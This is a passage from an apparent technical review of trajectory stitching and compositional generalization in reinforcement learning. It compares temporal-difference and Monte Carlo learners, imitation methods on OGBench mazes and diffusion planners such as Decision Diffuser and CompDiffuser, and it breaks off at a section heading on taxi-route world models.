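In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) dispute the conventional view, which assumes that recordings meet at a common state, such as state 3. Outside small worlds, they rarely do. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. If two recordings merely pass near each other, even a temporal-difference learner can connect them only if its network treats similar states alike. Perhaps stitching depends mostly on that ability, and a Monte Carlo learner with a good network could stitch too.

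In exact stitching, one recording leads from the start to a waypoint and another leads from the same waypoint to the goal. In generalized stitching, no waypoint connects to both the start and the goal, so the learner has to bridge a gap between different states.

To test both, they built a small world where an agent walks on a square grid, picks up boxes and puts them down. The goal is a picture of the grid with every box in its desired place. There are no walls and the agent can always lift a box again, so it can't get stuck. Even three boxes on a four-by-four grid allow 560 arrangements.

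The Quarters design tests exact stitching. In training, all boxes start in one quarter of the board and have to go to an adjacent quarter. In the test, they have to go to the diagonal quarter. An agent can get them there by combining two moves familiar from training, passing through a quarter adjacent to both the start and the goal.

The Few-to-Many design tests generalized stitching. In training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, but in the test it has to move all of them. No training episode starts with every box out of place, so the training data contains no path from such a starting point to a goal.

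Tests can also be closed or open. A test is closed if the agent can solve it entirely within states it knows from training, and open if typical solutions lead outside them. Few-to-Many is closed, because every arrangement of boxes is familiar and only its combination with the goal is new. Quarters is open when there are several boxes. If the agent carries one box straight to the diagonal quarter while the others are still at the start, it creates an arrangement it has never seen, and this unfamiliarity may make it fail even if it can stitch.

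The agents in these experiments learned values and used them to choose actions, rather than learning by imitation. They gathered their own data by acting during training, 500 million steps in all. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared three methods. DQN learns the value of each action, by default from temporal differences. Contrastive reinforcement learning is a Monte Carlo method that learns to distinguish between states a trajectory reached and states drawn at random. C-learning also trains a classifier of future states. Both DQN and C-learning have temporal-difference and Monte Carlo versions.

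On Quarters with a single box, DQN was almost perfect in both training and testing, while contrastive learning and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning did far worse in testing than in training. With more boxes, only DQN kept any worthwhile test performance. Temporal-difference learning helped, but even DQN, which uses it, fell to 0% in testing with four boxes.

The results were different in Few-to-Many, where agents trained on moving two boxes and were tested on moving three. Performance dropped only slightly for contrastive learning and both versions of C-learning, and hardly at all for the temporal-difference version of DQN. Contrastive learning also did well after training on three boxes out of four. Only the Monte Carlo version of DQN did badly, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect it had explored too little. All methods lost more performance when more of the boxes were on their targets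 in training.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the network that estimates values, from two layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. This narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of learner, and it had a larger effect than the choice of learner. Results got worse with a network designed so that a direct trip can never be longer than a detour. They conclude that network size may matter more for stitching than temporal-difference learning.

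The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they compared network sizes only on Few-to-Many, where Monte Carlo learners were already doing well. Temporal-difference learning had a clear advantage on Quarters. The one-box version of Quarters is closest to the five-state example, since a single box can't form an unfamiliar arrangement. A larger network might close that gap as well, but the experiments did not test this on Quarters.

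Letting the agents gather their own data also weakens the claim that the test pairs were new. An exploring agent can lift a box that already stands on its target and put it somewhere else. If it has also moved the other two, relabelling turns the episode into practice at moving three boxes. Researchers can rule this out with a fixed dataset because they can check what it contains. The benefit of size was found in networks that estimate values, so it doesn't contradict the finding that extra layers failed to help Decision Transformer.

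### Imitators against value learners on fixed data

Temporal-difference learners often do no better than imitators on fixed recordings that require stitching. OGBench, a widely used set of goal-reaching tasks, includes "stitch" datasets whose recordings span at most four maze cells, while the tests cover longer trips. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on seven of these datasets and one manipulation dataset. Plain imitation averaged 26% success, and two standard temporal-difference methods averaged 16% and 8%.

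Subgoals improve results, at least in easier mazes. *MSPR* (2026) reports 93% for HIQL in a medium-sized walker maze, against 45% for plain imitation. But in a large maze seen through images, HIQL scored 28% and plain imitation 24%, and every other method scored 15% or less. The argument about 4, 3 and 2 depends on each estimate being accurate before the next one builds on it. In a large maze with a walking robot, errors can build up along with the value, and Lawson and colleagues point out that bootstrapping is particularly unstable when the learner can't collect new data to correct itself.

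This is the practical reason for trying to improve imitation without it. Lawson and colleagues change how the policy represents its goal. If the network represents a distant goal much as it represents a waypoint to that goal, the policy gains the planning invariance described earlier. In the five-state world, the representation of goal 4 would have to resemble that of goal 3, since the data do contain the right action in state 2 for goal 3.

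They add a second objective to imitation to produce such resemblances. The network must predict its representation of a state a random number of steps later in the same recording from its representation of the current state and the action. It must also predict backwards. Because one network represents all the recordings, states close together in time tend to end up with similar representations even if they appear in different recordings, although no training step explicitly joins two recordings.

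*Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) had tried a related idea, training the network to pull together the representations of states from the same recording and push apart those of randomly drawn states. This raised success in a large walker maze from 3.4% to 12.8%, although one temporal-difference method reached 18.5%. Lawson and colleagues leave out the term that pushes states apart, arguing that it does harm here because two states that never share a recording, like 2 and 4, may still lie on one useful path.

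It raised average success on the eight datasets from 26% to 35%. The version with pushing reached 27%, and one that learned its representation from temporal differences reached 32%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks without images, where the average rose from 21% to 33%, compared with a rise from 34% to 37% on image-based tasks. Lawson and colleagues also tried four weights for the added objective in each environment and reported the best, while plain imitation has no such weight to tune.

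Another approach, from Lei and colleagues, gives the policy the state, the goal and an estimate of how likely the action is to lead to the goal. At test time, the model first predicts the highest probability that the data support, and the policy then chooses an action that matches it. In their five-state example, the correct first action has a probability of one half and the wrong one a probability of zero, so giving the policy a value of one half makes it choose the correct action.

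The probability of one half is correct for the mixture policy, but no recording that begins with this action reaches the goal. A model fitted exactly to what followed in each recording would therefore estimate the probability as zero, as Monte Carlo value learning does. The method can work only if its estimates generalize between similar states, which is plausible in a maze but impossible in a table of five separate states.

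The method worked to some extent in practice. It improved both Decision Transformer and the *RvS* network on all the rebuilt ball mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, and outperformed temporal data augmentation there. A version that uses returns instead of goals scored 316 in total on six D4RL walker datasets, compared with 126 for Decision Transformer and 371 and 432 for two temporal-difference methods. The second comparison is weaker evidence of stitching, since most test pairs in D4RL's mazes turned out to be familiar. *QHyer* (2026), a later method of the same type, shows a successful stitched path in one of these mazes, again without bootstrapping.

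Distant goals remain a problem for all the imitation methods that Lawson and colleagues tested. Success began to fall when the shortest path to the goal exceeded four cells, the length of the longest recordings, though it fell most slowly with their own method. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), which tests a diffusion planner, reports that test trips in the giant maze can be up to 30 blocks long. The most distant goals there require a policy to join about eight recordings, and none of the methods that Lawson and colleagues compared could reach them.

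## Diffusion planners given combinations of constraints or skills

The policies in the mazes received one goal at a time. With a diffusion planner, a user can easily request two conditions that appeared only separately in training, because a program can combine them by adding up the model's outputs. A diffusion planner generates a whole sequence of future states by removing noise from it step by step. (Planners of this type can also join short trajectories into long ones, which is a separate problem.) An early and influential example is Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*

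### From noise to a plan

Decision Diffuser represents a plan as a table in which each column holds the robot's state at one future moment. To train the network, Decision Diffuser adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to a recorded sequence of states and has the network predict the noise. The network also receives a label, such as the recording's return, a constraint the recording satisfies or the skill it shows. Training omits the label in a quarter of the examples, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without a label.

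Planning starts from a table of pure noise, in which the program fills in the states that the robot has just observed. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and this repeats 100 times. At each step the network makes one prediction with the label y and one with the blank label ∅, and the program combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω [ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)]

This method is called classifier-free guidance. In the equation, x is the noisy plan, ε is the predicted noise, and the bracket is the difference the label makes to that prediction. The guidance scale ω multiplies this difference. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the label, and Decision Diffuser uses scales between 1.2 and 1.8 to push the plan further towards the condition. If the network's prediction didn't depend on the label, the bracket would be zero and changing ω would have no effect.

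The finished plan contains states but no motor commands. A second network, the inverse-dynamics model, takes two successive states and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. The robot executes one action, observes the result and plans again. Ajay and colleagues left actions out of the plan because motor torques change abruptly, which makes them hard for a diffusion model to generate. In a block-pushing task controlled by torques, their planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 71.8% for a version that generated states and actions together. With smoother position commands, the two versions did equally well.

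The inverse-dynamics model also limits how new a plan can be. The plan can arrange steps in a new sequence, but the model learns from pairs of successive states in the recordings, so its actions may be wrong for a step unlike any of those pairs.

### Adding conditions together

Suppose that we want a plan x that meets two conditions, y₁ and y₂. By Bayes' rule, the density of such plans is

q(x | y₁, y₂) ∝ q(x) q(y₁, y₂ | x).

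If the conditions are independent given the plan, the last term splits into q(y₁ | x) q(y₂ | x). Applying Bayes' rule to each part gives

q(x | y₁, y₂) ∝ q(x) · [q(x | y₁) / q(x)] · [q(x | y₂) / q(x)].

We then take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and differentiate with respect to x. The derivative of a log-density is called its score, and it points towards more probable plans. The noise that a diffusion network predicts is proportional to the score with its sign reversed, so the same sum applies to the predictions:

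ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω Σᵢ [ε(x, yᵢ) − ε(x, ∅)]

This is classifier-free guidance with one bracket for each condition. The network never has to process two labels at once.

Independence here means that once we know the plan, learning that it meets one condition tells us nothing more about whether it meets the other. This is trivially true if the plan determines whether both conditions are met, as it does when they concern where the robot ends up. But the program applies the rule to noisy plans, which don't determine this. If noise hides the endpoint, learning that the robot ends inside one circle may well tell us something about whether it ends outside another. Ajay and colleagues state the assumption for the clean plan in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix requires it for the noisy plan.

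A plan consisting of a single number shows why this matters. Let x be the place on a line where a robot stops, and let N(m, v) be a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Without any condition, x follows N(0, 4). One condition favours the right and gives N(1, 1), and the other favours the left and gives N(−1, 1). The score of N(m, v) is −(x − m)/v, so with no noise and a guidance scale of 1 the rule gives

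−x/4 + [−(x − 1) + x/4] + [−(x + 1) + x/4] = −7x/4.

This is the score of N(0, 4/7). The robot should stop near the middle, which is reasonably plausible under both conditions, and the spread is narrower than under either condition alone.

If we add noise with variance 1, as happens partway through planning, the three curves become N(0, 5), N(1, 2) and N(−1, 2), and the rule combines them into N(0, 1.25). (Actual diffusion models also shrink x as they add noise, which doesn't affect the argument.) But the curve we want is N(0, 4/7) with the same noise added, which is N(0, 1.57). The summed score therefore pulls x towards the centre too strongly. If we start from very heavy noise and remove it in tiny steps, the final variance is 7/16, or about 0.44, instead of 0.57. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, it is only 0.25.

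The general reason, given in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023), is that adding noise to a product of densities does not yield the product of the noisy densities. Guidance scales above 1 cause the same problem even with one condition. Du and colleagues kept the summed score but changed the sampler to take several small random steps at each noise level, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. These steps let x settle into the density that the summed score describes at that level, which is the intended density once the noise is gone. The procedure can take five times as long as ordinary sampling.

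They tested it on pictures of one to five cubes, each labelled with the position of just one cube. Ordinary sampling put every requested cube in the right place in 70.8% of pictures when the request specified one position, and in 57.4% when it specified five. The best combination of sampler and network raised these figures to 91.6% and 72.7%. Much of the gain did not come from combining conditions, since accuracy rose even for a single position. The training data already included pictures of five cubes, so only a request that specified all five positions was new.

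### What the rule cannot produce

In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out that the combined density is zero wherever the density for either condition is zero. So even with a perfect sampler and exactly learned densities, the rule can only return plans that the training data for each condition already allow.

Bradley and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures that contain one object each. Asking for an object at the lower left and another at the upper right should give two objects, but neither condition allows a picture with two objects. In the experiment, requests for several objects often produced an empty scene. When they replaced the unconditional model in the formula with a model of empty scenes, the image generator, which corresponds to the planner, could place several objects in one picture, although quality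 fell as the number of objects grew.

They also prove that adding scores is correct at every noise level if each condition controls its own part of x and leaves the other parts as they are in the background distribution, and if the parts are independent of each other. Ordinary sampling then produces the right combination. For example, a condition on how far north a robot ends up could be combined with one on how far east, if the two positions are otherwise unrelated. The guarantee also holds if the coordinates are rotated, but not if they are distorted in other ways. It doesn't apply to the example on the line, because both conditions there act on the same number.

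Conditions that conflict over the same features often combine badly. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" produced a sensible picture, but combining it with "photo of a horse" produced a strange one, because the dog and horse conditions both determine the main subject.

The line also shows what happens when two conditions can't both be met. If the conditions are instead N(10, 0.01) and N(−10, 0.01), the robot has to stop very close to both 10 and −10. The rule then returns roughly N(0, 0.005), a narrow peak at a position that is very unlikely under either condition. Before the combined density is rescaled to sum to one, it is tiny everywhere, which would be a warning that the request is impossible. But a score depends only on how the density changes from place to place, so it doesn't preserve this warning.

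Du and colleagues found that even their improved sampler failed when the two densities didn't overlap. Decision Diffuser also requires that some plan satisfy all the conditions, and Ajay and colleagues report that it behaves incoherently when none does. The planner therefore returns a plan even when the request is infeasible, and something other than the planner has to detect that the plan is useless.

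### Circles and towers

The simplest test of Decision Diffuser uses two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 0.7. Each of 1,000 training trajectories is labelled as ending either inside the larger circle or outside the smaller one. The planner then has to satisfy both constraints by ending in the ring between the circles. It succeeded every time on the single constraints and in 91.3% of trials on the combination.

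Ajay and colleagues don't make clear how new this behaviour was. They write that each training trajectory satisfies only one of the available constraints. If that is literally true, no recording ended in the ring, and the planner's success must have come from the network's generalization, because the exact rule would have had nothing to return. But they may mean only that each trajectory had one label. The ring makes up 51% of the larger circle's area, so if the endpoints of the trajectories labelled as ending in that circle were spread evenly over it, about half of those trajectories already satisfied both constraints. Even then, a planner that ignored the second constraint should succeed only about half the time, so the 91.3% success rate suggests that both constraints influenced the plan.

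The literal reading can't be right for the second test, in which a simulated robot arm stacks four blocks. The training data were 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with a constraint such as "block A is higher than block B". At test time the planner had to put three of the four blocks in a given order, which combines two such constraints. A conventional controller turned the planned states into arm movements.

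| Task | Success with one constraint | Success with combined constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a single tower | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Rearrangement | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so the combinations were about as easy as the single constraints. Ajay and colleagues say that the planner had never received demonstrations for the combined constraints. However, the demonstrations probably included the behaviour that those combinations required. The paper's appendix describes them as towers of four blocks. Such a tower puts all its blocks in order, so it satisfies six constraints of this type, whatever its label mentions. If every order was equally common, about one demonstration in six, or some 1,700 in total, had any given three blocks in the requested order.

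The result is still evidence that the conditions control the plan. Under the same assumption about the orders, a system that stacked perfectly but ignored the conditions would satisfy a single constraint half the time, not far below 58.0%. It would put three blocks in the right order only a sixth of the time, or a third of the time if it followed just one of the two constraints. The planner succeeded in 60.3% of trials, well above both. It seems to have selected suitable towers from among familiar ones, and the stacking itself may have kept it from doing better.

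In the rearrangement task, one set of blocks must be above another. The planner may achieve this by building two towers, whereas the demonstrations show only one, so the task comes closer to new behaviour. But a single tower can satisfy some of these requirements, and the success rate doesn't measure how often the planner built two.

### Two gaits at once

The third test uses a simulated four-legged robot. Ajay and colleagues trained the planner on 2,500 demonstrations each of bounding, pacing and trotting, and then added together the guidance for two gaits. A separately trained classifier classified the robot's gait from stretches of 10 states.

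| Command | Bounding | Pacing | Trotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 98.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Pace | 0.9% | 97.7% | 1.4% |
| Bound and pace | 60.1% | 38.5% | 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of time. (The paper's text swaps the two main figures for the combined command, giving 38.5% for bounding and 60.1% for pacing.) Within one run, the classifier's label switched back and forth between the two gaits.

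Whether this is a new skill depends on what we count as one. The robot uses a gait it knows at almost every moment, and only the switch between gaits, which it makes without a demonstration, is new. Switching while running takes some coordination, and a robot that replayed recordings could not do it. But adding the two conditions doesn't specify when to switch or how long to keep each gait, so a user couldn't request ten steps of bounding followed by ten of pacing this way.

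Under the rule, a plan should be probable under both conditions, so the rule doesn't quite predict alternation either. A run that is half bounding is very improbable as an example of pacing. Bounding and pacing are more like the dog and the horse than the dog and the red hat, because each determines how the whole body moves. One possible explanation for the alternation is that the network's filters each cover a short stretch of time, so different parts of a plan can settle on different gaits. The classifier can't confirm that the robot alternates, because it would have to label even a blend of the two gaits as bounding, pacing or trotting. Ajay and colleagues also rely on videos, in which the robot appears to switch between gaits.

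In a further experiment, they gave the network the sum of the two gait labels as input instead of adding its outputs, and it failed to produce any gait. This suggests the network had learned to respond to each command separately but not to a combined command, so the formula for adding outputs did the combining. This may make no difference to the user, but it means the flexibility comes from a rule that engineers wrote, which works only as well as its assumptions hold.

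### More obstacles than in training

Adding obstacles is a harder test because they can block the familiar path. In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a point moving through a maze, a seven-joint robot arm, and two such arms working side by side. Each had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

Their method builds on an old idea in robotics. A potential is a function that is low at the goal and high near obstacles, so a robot can find its way by moving downhill. The potentials of different obstacles can be added together. In the classical version, however, the robot can get stuck at a low point that isn't the goal. Luo and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model whose potential is defined over whole paths and is low for those that avoid the obstacles. Removing noise from a random path amounts to moving it downhill on this potential.

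The model trains on scenes with a fixed number of obstacles. If it trains with four and the test scene has six, the program makes two overlapping groups, obstacles 1 to 4 and obstacles 3 to 6, and adds the potentials for both groups. As with the gaits, the network only receives inputs of a familiar kind. Luo and colleagues compared this method with giving the same type of model all the obstacles at once, using 100 new scenes with 20 start-goal pairs in each.

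| Robot | Obstacles in training | Obstacles in test | Success, all obstacles at once | Success, groups added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 6 | 9 | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| One arm | 4 | 7 | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| Two arms | 5 | 9 | 58.1% | 87.8% |

The advantage is largest for the two arms, where the planner has the least room for error. With five obstacles, as in training, it succeeded in 97.7% of trials. Adding four more lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points.

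Luo and colleagues note that the sum is exact only if the constraints are independent. Their formula also adds whole potentials, whereas Decision Diffuser's rule subtracts the unconditional part. Anything the groups have in common, such as a preference for smooth paths, therefore counts more than once. In the example on the line, leaving out the subtraction would give N(0, 1/2) instead of N(0, 4/7). An error of this size hardly matters to a planner that has to find one path without collisions, not reproduce the right spread of paths. This may be why the rule works well here even though it is approximate.

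These results are better evidence of flexible planning than the towers are, because the obstacles are in new places and a path copied from training would often hit one. However, the success rates also depend on a collision checker. The planner proposes 20 paths for each problem, and the checker picks one that has no collisions. If all the arm's paths collide, the planner gets up to five attempts to repair the faulty sections. With two arms, the average number of collision checks per problem rose from 122 with five obstacles to 648 with nine, so the checker did much more work in the unfamiliar scenes. The version that received all the obstacles at once needed even more checks, 761, and still failed more often, so checking can't explain the advantage of adding groups. But a planner that ignored the extra obstacles would also pass some trials with 20 proposals and a reliable checker, so the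 87.8% partly reflects the checker's ability to reject bad plans.

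## Diffusion planners that join short trajectories into long plans

A diffusion planner can also join parts of its training data into a plan that starts like one recording and ends like another. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of this stitching with a planner called Diffuser. Trained only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped plans that switched from one path to another where the two crossed.

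To plan a path, the program sets the first state to the start and the last state to the goal, and resets both after every denoising step. The network fills in the states between them.

Suppose the training data contains two straight paths that cross, one from the top left to the bottom right and the other from the bottom left to the top right. The user asks for a path from the top left to the top right, which the data doesn't contain. If the network adjusts each state using only the states just before and after it, the states near the start come to resemble the first path and those near the goal come to resemble the second. Each denoising step spreads these influences a little further inwards until they meet at the crossing, where both paths are plausible, and the plan forms a V. A network that used the whole plan could learn that no recorded path joins this start to this goal, which would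 make the V improbable. Even a network that uses only neighboring states must tolerate a small departure from its data at the corner of the V, because the recorded paths don't bend.

Janner and colleagues present the V-shaped plans as an illustration, without a success rate. Diffuser also did far better than earlier methods on the D4RL mazes, but most test pairs in those mazes turned out to be familiar. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* reports that Decision Diffuser, a planner of the same type, succeeded in 0%, 30% and 0% of trials in the three ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues rebuilt with new pairs.

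### What the network has to ignore

Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, point to two properties of the network to explain why such a planner joins paths in one case and fails in another. One is a local receptive field, which means that the network predicts each moment of the plan from nearby moments only. The other is shift equivariance, which means that it treats a movement the same way wherever it occurs in the plan. A robot that has only picked up cubes at the beginning of its recordings can then also pick one up at the end.

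Janner and colleagues credited Diffuser with the first property because its filters each cover a short stretch of time. But its network, a U-Net, also compresses the plan and expands it again, which lets distant moments influence each other. Clark and Shkurti found that Diffuser had neither property. When trained on the small datasets typical of robotics, it mostly produced plans whose parts had all occurred together in one recording.

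They therefore built Eq-Net, a network with small filters and no compression, and tested it on maze start-goal pairs held out of the training data.

| Network | Local? | Shift-equivariant? | Success on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | no | no | 0% |
| U-Net trained on time-shifted recordings | no | approximately | 0.4% |
| Eq-Net with added position labels | yes | no | 13.4% |
| Eq-Net | yes | yes | 83.8% |

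Locality mattered more than shift equivariance, but neither had much effect alone. In a task with a real robot arm, the models were trained on three recordings. Two showed a cube being moved, each within a different area, and the third connected the areas. The arm then had to carry a cube from one area to the other. Eq-Net succeeded in 77% of trials, and the U-Net and a transformer succeeded in none.

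A network can also learn locality from data. When Clark and Shkurti increased the maze recordings from 10 to 10,000, all three types of network began to produce new routes, and the stretch of plan that influenced each prediction generally shrank. This may explain why Diffuser could join straight paths, if the recordings covered its simple world densely enough. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* reports a similar inconsistency in image generators, which could draw more objects than any training picture contained, but only in some set-ups.

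### CompDiffuser: a plan in overlapping chunks

Another way to keep distant parts of a plan from influencing each other directly is to generate the plan in pieces. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* introduces CompDiffuser, a planner that uses a single network for all the pieces. In training, the network learns to restore a short recording that has had noise added. To guide the restoration, it also receives separately noised copies of the recording's first and last stretches, or the exact start or goal state in place of one of them.

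Planning then takes four steps:

1. The user chooses the number of chunks, K, and the program fills each chunk with noise.
2. The program gives the start state to the first chunk and the goal to the last. On every other side, a chunk receives the noisy stretch that it shares with its neighbour.
3. The network removes a little noise from every chunk, the program passes on the updated stretches, and this repeats until no noise is left.
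4. The program blends the overlaps into one path.

The hints come from the same recording as the chunk during training, but during planning they come from a neighbouring chunk that may resemble a different recording. This lets the planner join behaviour from different recordings into one plan. The middle chunks never receive the goal directly, so it can affect them only through the chain of neighbours.

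The program can update all chunks in parallel, with each using its neighbours' versions from the previous step, or in sequence, with each using the newly updated version of the chunk before it. Updating in sequence raised success from 48% to 65% in the largest maze for the four-legged walker (the "ant"). It's slower, taking 5.0 seconds instead of 2.7 to produce a plan in the largest ball maze.

These are OGBench's "stitch" mazes, where each recording covers at most four blocks and test routes are up to 30 blocks long. The table gives success rates for the ant.

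| Maze | Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning | HIQL (value learning) | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 45% | 94% | 96% |
| Large | 3% | 67% | 86% |
| Giant | 0% | 21% | 65% |

With a simulated humanoid in the giant maze, CompDiffuser had a 67% success rate, compared with 12% for HIQL. CompDiffuser also solved every test in the three rebuilt ball mazes where Decision Diffuser had mostly failed.

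The ant's 65% success rate in the giant maze depends heavily on replanning. If the ant strays too far from its path, the program generates a new plan from its current position. With only one plan per trial, success falls to 27%, not far above HIQL. The comparison with replanning still seems fair, since a policy like HIQL also reacts to the ant's current position. The ball is easier to steer, and without replanning its success rate drops only from 68% to 53%. Much of the ant's difficulty therefore probably lies in following a plan rather than in making one.

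### Plans that go through walls

Because the program fixes both ends, the planned path almost always reaches the goal, and the errors appear in between. In one failed plan, several chunks advanced only two or three blocks each, so the chunk between them had to cover more distance than any training recording did, and it went straight through the walls. In other cases the plan was sound, but the inverse-dynamics model chose leg movements that did not follow it. One ant failed to make a right turn and got stuck.

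The number of chunks, K, has to suit the length of the route. For a route across the giant maze that needs at least eight chunks, plans with three to six chunks start and end correctly but have gaps in the middle. Extra chunks do little harm, because the path goes back and forth to use up the surplus length. Across the giant ball maze's five tasks, success without replanning stayed between 50% and 56% with seven to twelve chunks. But the user sets K by hand, so they have to know roughly how long the route is before the planner finds it.

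### Why neighbouring chunks disagree

*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to the way CompDiffuser combines its chunks. An ordinary diffusion model makes a plan more probable by following the gradient of its log-probability. The paper shows that CompDiffuser's combined update generally isn't the gradient of any function of the whole plan.

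We can explain this with a chunk of two positions. Let b be the position on its boundary and x the one in its interior, and suppose the network predicts that x equals b. The energy E = ½(x − b)² measures their disagreement and is lowest when they agree. Moving downhill on E changes x in proportion to b − x and b in proportion to x − b, so each moves towards the other.

CompDiffuser makes only the first of these moves. It also changes b, but towards the neighbouring chunk's prediction, which doesn't use x. These changes can't be the slopes of any landscape, because in a landscape x must affect the slope in the direction of b as much as b affects the slope in the direction of x. Sun and colleagues call the missing part the boundary reaction term. Without it, a chunk whose interior is between two possible routes doesn't move its boundary towards either.

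They illustrate the consequence with plans made of single numbers. A valid plan starts and ends at 0, and in between it stays near +1 or near −1 without switching. Each training chunk has only three consecutive numbers, and chunks near +1 and near −1 are both common. CompDiffuser did well on short plans but much worse on plans three times as long, many of which jumped between +1 and −1 because chunks that were plausible individually followed different routes.

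Their own planner adds up the energies of all the chunks,

E = (1/2σ²) Σₖ ‖xₖ − μₖ(bₖ)‖²,

where xₖ is the part of chunk k under correction, μₖ(bₖ) is the network's prediction for it given the boundary bₖ, and σ is the noise level. (The full version also weights the overlaps, so that they don't count twice.) The planner uses the downhill direction of E to correct a sampler much like CompDiffuser's. On the long toy plans this raised the success rate, and Sun and colleagues report the best results so far on a range of OGBench stitching tasks at nearly CompDiffuser's speed.

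The correction guarantees that a landscape exists, but that landscape may still be the wrong one. In the earlier example of a robot stopping on a line, the summed scores were the slope of a real density, but that density was too narrow.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, find a related error in older planners that average the overlaps. These planners multiply the probabilities of neighbouring chunks and divide by the probability of the state they share. This is correct if the shared state contains all the information that one chunk gives about the other. A noisy version of that state lacks some of this information, so the formula fails during denoising even if it holds for finished plans. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the current estimates of the finished plan made from each chunk, instead of the noisy states,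 and adjust the chunks until the estimates agree where the chunks meet.

### Every start with every goal

This method was tested on a benchmark where the plan is a sequence of images. Each of four simulated scenes has N starting arrangements and N goal arrangements, but the demonstrations cover only N of the N × N possible start-goal pairs. The remaining pairs test new combinations. In total, the scenes have 18 seen pairs and 82 unseen pairs. Each cell gives success on seen pairs, then on unseen pairs.

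| Scene | Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning | Goal-conditioned diffusion policy | CompDiffuser | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 85%, 13% | 96%, 42% | 60%, 51% | 97%, 96% |
| Drawer | 30%, 7% | 50%, 18% | 20%, 18% | 53%, 52% |
| Cube | 26%, 5% | 60%, 24% | 32%, 34% | 64%, 65% |
| Puzzle | 19%, 0% | 47%, 12% | 10%, 9% | 50%, 50% |

Overall, the new planner succeeded on 59% of seen pairs and 54% of unseen pairs. The diffusion policy, which generates actions instead of a chain of images, succeeded on 56% of seen pairs but only 15% of unseen ones. CompDiffuser scored 17% and 16%. We would expect such a small gap from a planner that combines short trajectories freely, but CompDiffuser's plans often failed even on seen pairs. On a real robot with two starts and two goals, the new planner succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on pairs that had not been demonstrated and 16 of 20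 on those that had.

The diffusion policy's result differs from that of Clark and Shkurti, who found that a policy of this type, which generates short actions and replans often, produced many new combinations. Their comparison counted any new trajectory the policy produced, whereas the benchmark requires the particular combination shown by the goal image, and the policy's network has seen each goal with only one start. Generating shorter actions doesn't remove this problem, which also made the imitators fail in the mazes.

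Planners that join short trajectories don't use the distant goal as a label for every action, so none of their networks needs a training example that pairs the start with that goal. Eq-Net and the planner of Zhang and colleagues fix the goal as the final state of the plan, and CompDiffuser conditions only the last chunk on it.

### A new route made of familiar movements

These plans follow new routes. A 30-block trip can't be a replay of a four-block recording, and the same planner finds different trips for different goals. The plans can also use skills in a new order. In one OGBench task, some recordings show the ant walking without a ball and others show it dribbling one. CompDiffuser planned trips in which the ant first walked across the arena to the ball and then dribbled it to the goal, a sequence that no recording contains.

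Each chunk has to look like a stretch of some recording, so the local movements are not new. When the route requires a chunk unlike any recording, the planner produces a path through a wall. In the main maze tests, the plan includes only the ant's position on the floor. When it also included the joints' positions and velocities, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%.

The designers supply much of the composition. In CompDiffuser, they chose the number of chunks, the length of the overlaps and when to replan, and they decided that distant parts of a plan should affect each other only through neighbours. The designers supply even more in the planner of Zhang and colleagues, where the network takes only a noisy chunk as input and the sampling program imposes the start, the goal and the agreement between chunks. The network learns which short movements are possible and which can follow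 one another. This is a substantial contribution, because nobody marks the places where two recordings can join, and the planner has to find a chain of such places that leads to the goal. Eq-Net's designers contribute less, mostly through the network's architecture. The U-Net that Clark and Shkurti trained on 10,000 recordings comes closest to learning composition from data, though they used far fewer recordings for most of their robot tasks.

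Fixing the goal in the plan also changes how the method can fail. An imitator can ignore its goal and go somewhere else, while these planners always include the goal but can connect it to the start by an impossible step. A plan that ends in the right place is therefore not evidence of a workable route. The success rates are better evidence, because the ant or the robot arm had to carry out the plan. But CompDiffuser receives no map, and its only information about the walls comes from where its recordings went. If someone closed a corridor after training, its chunks would still run through it.

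## A taxi-route predictor and a language-model agent on altered maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find their way around Manhattan from lists of turns. The transformers also had no map, but a language-model agent tested in 2026 had the whole map in its prompt, so its errors need a different explanation.

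### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

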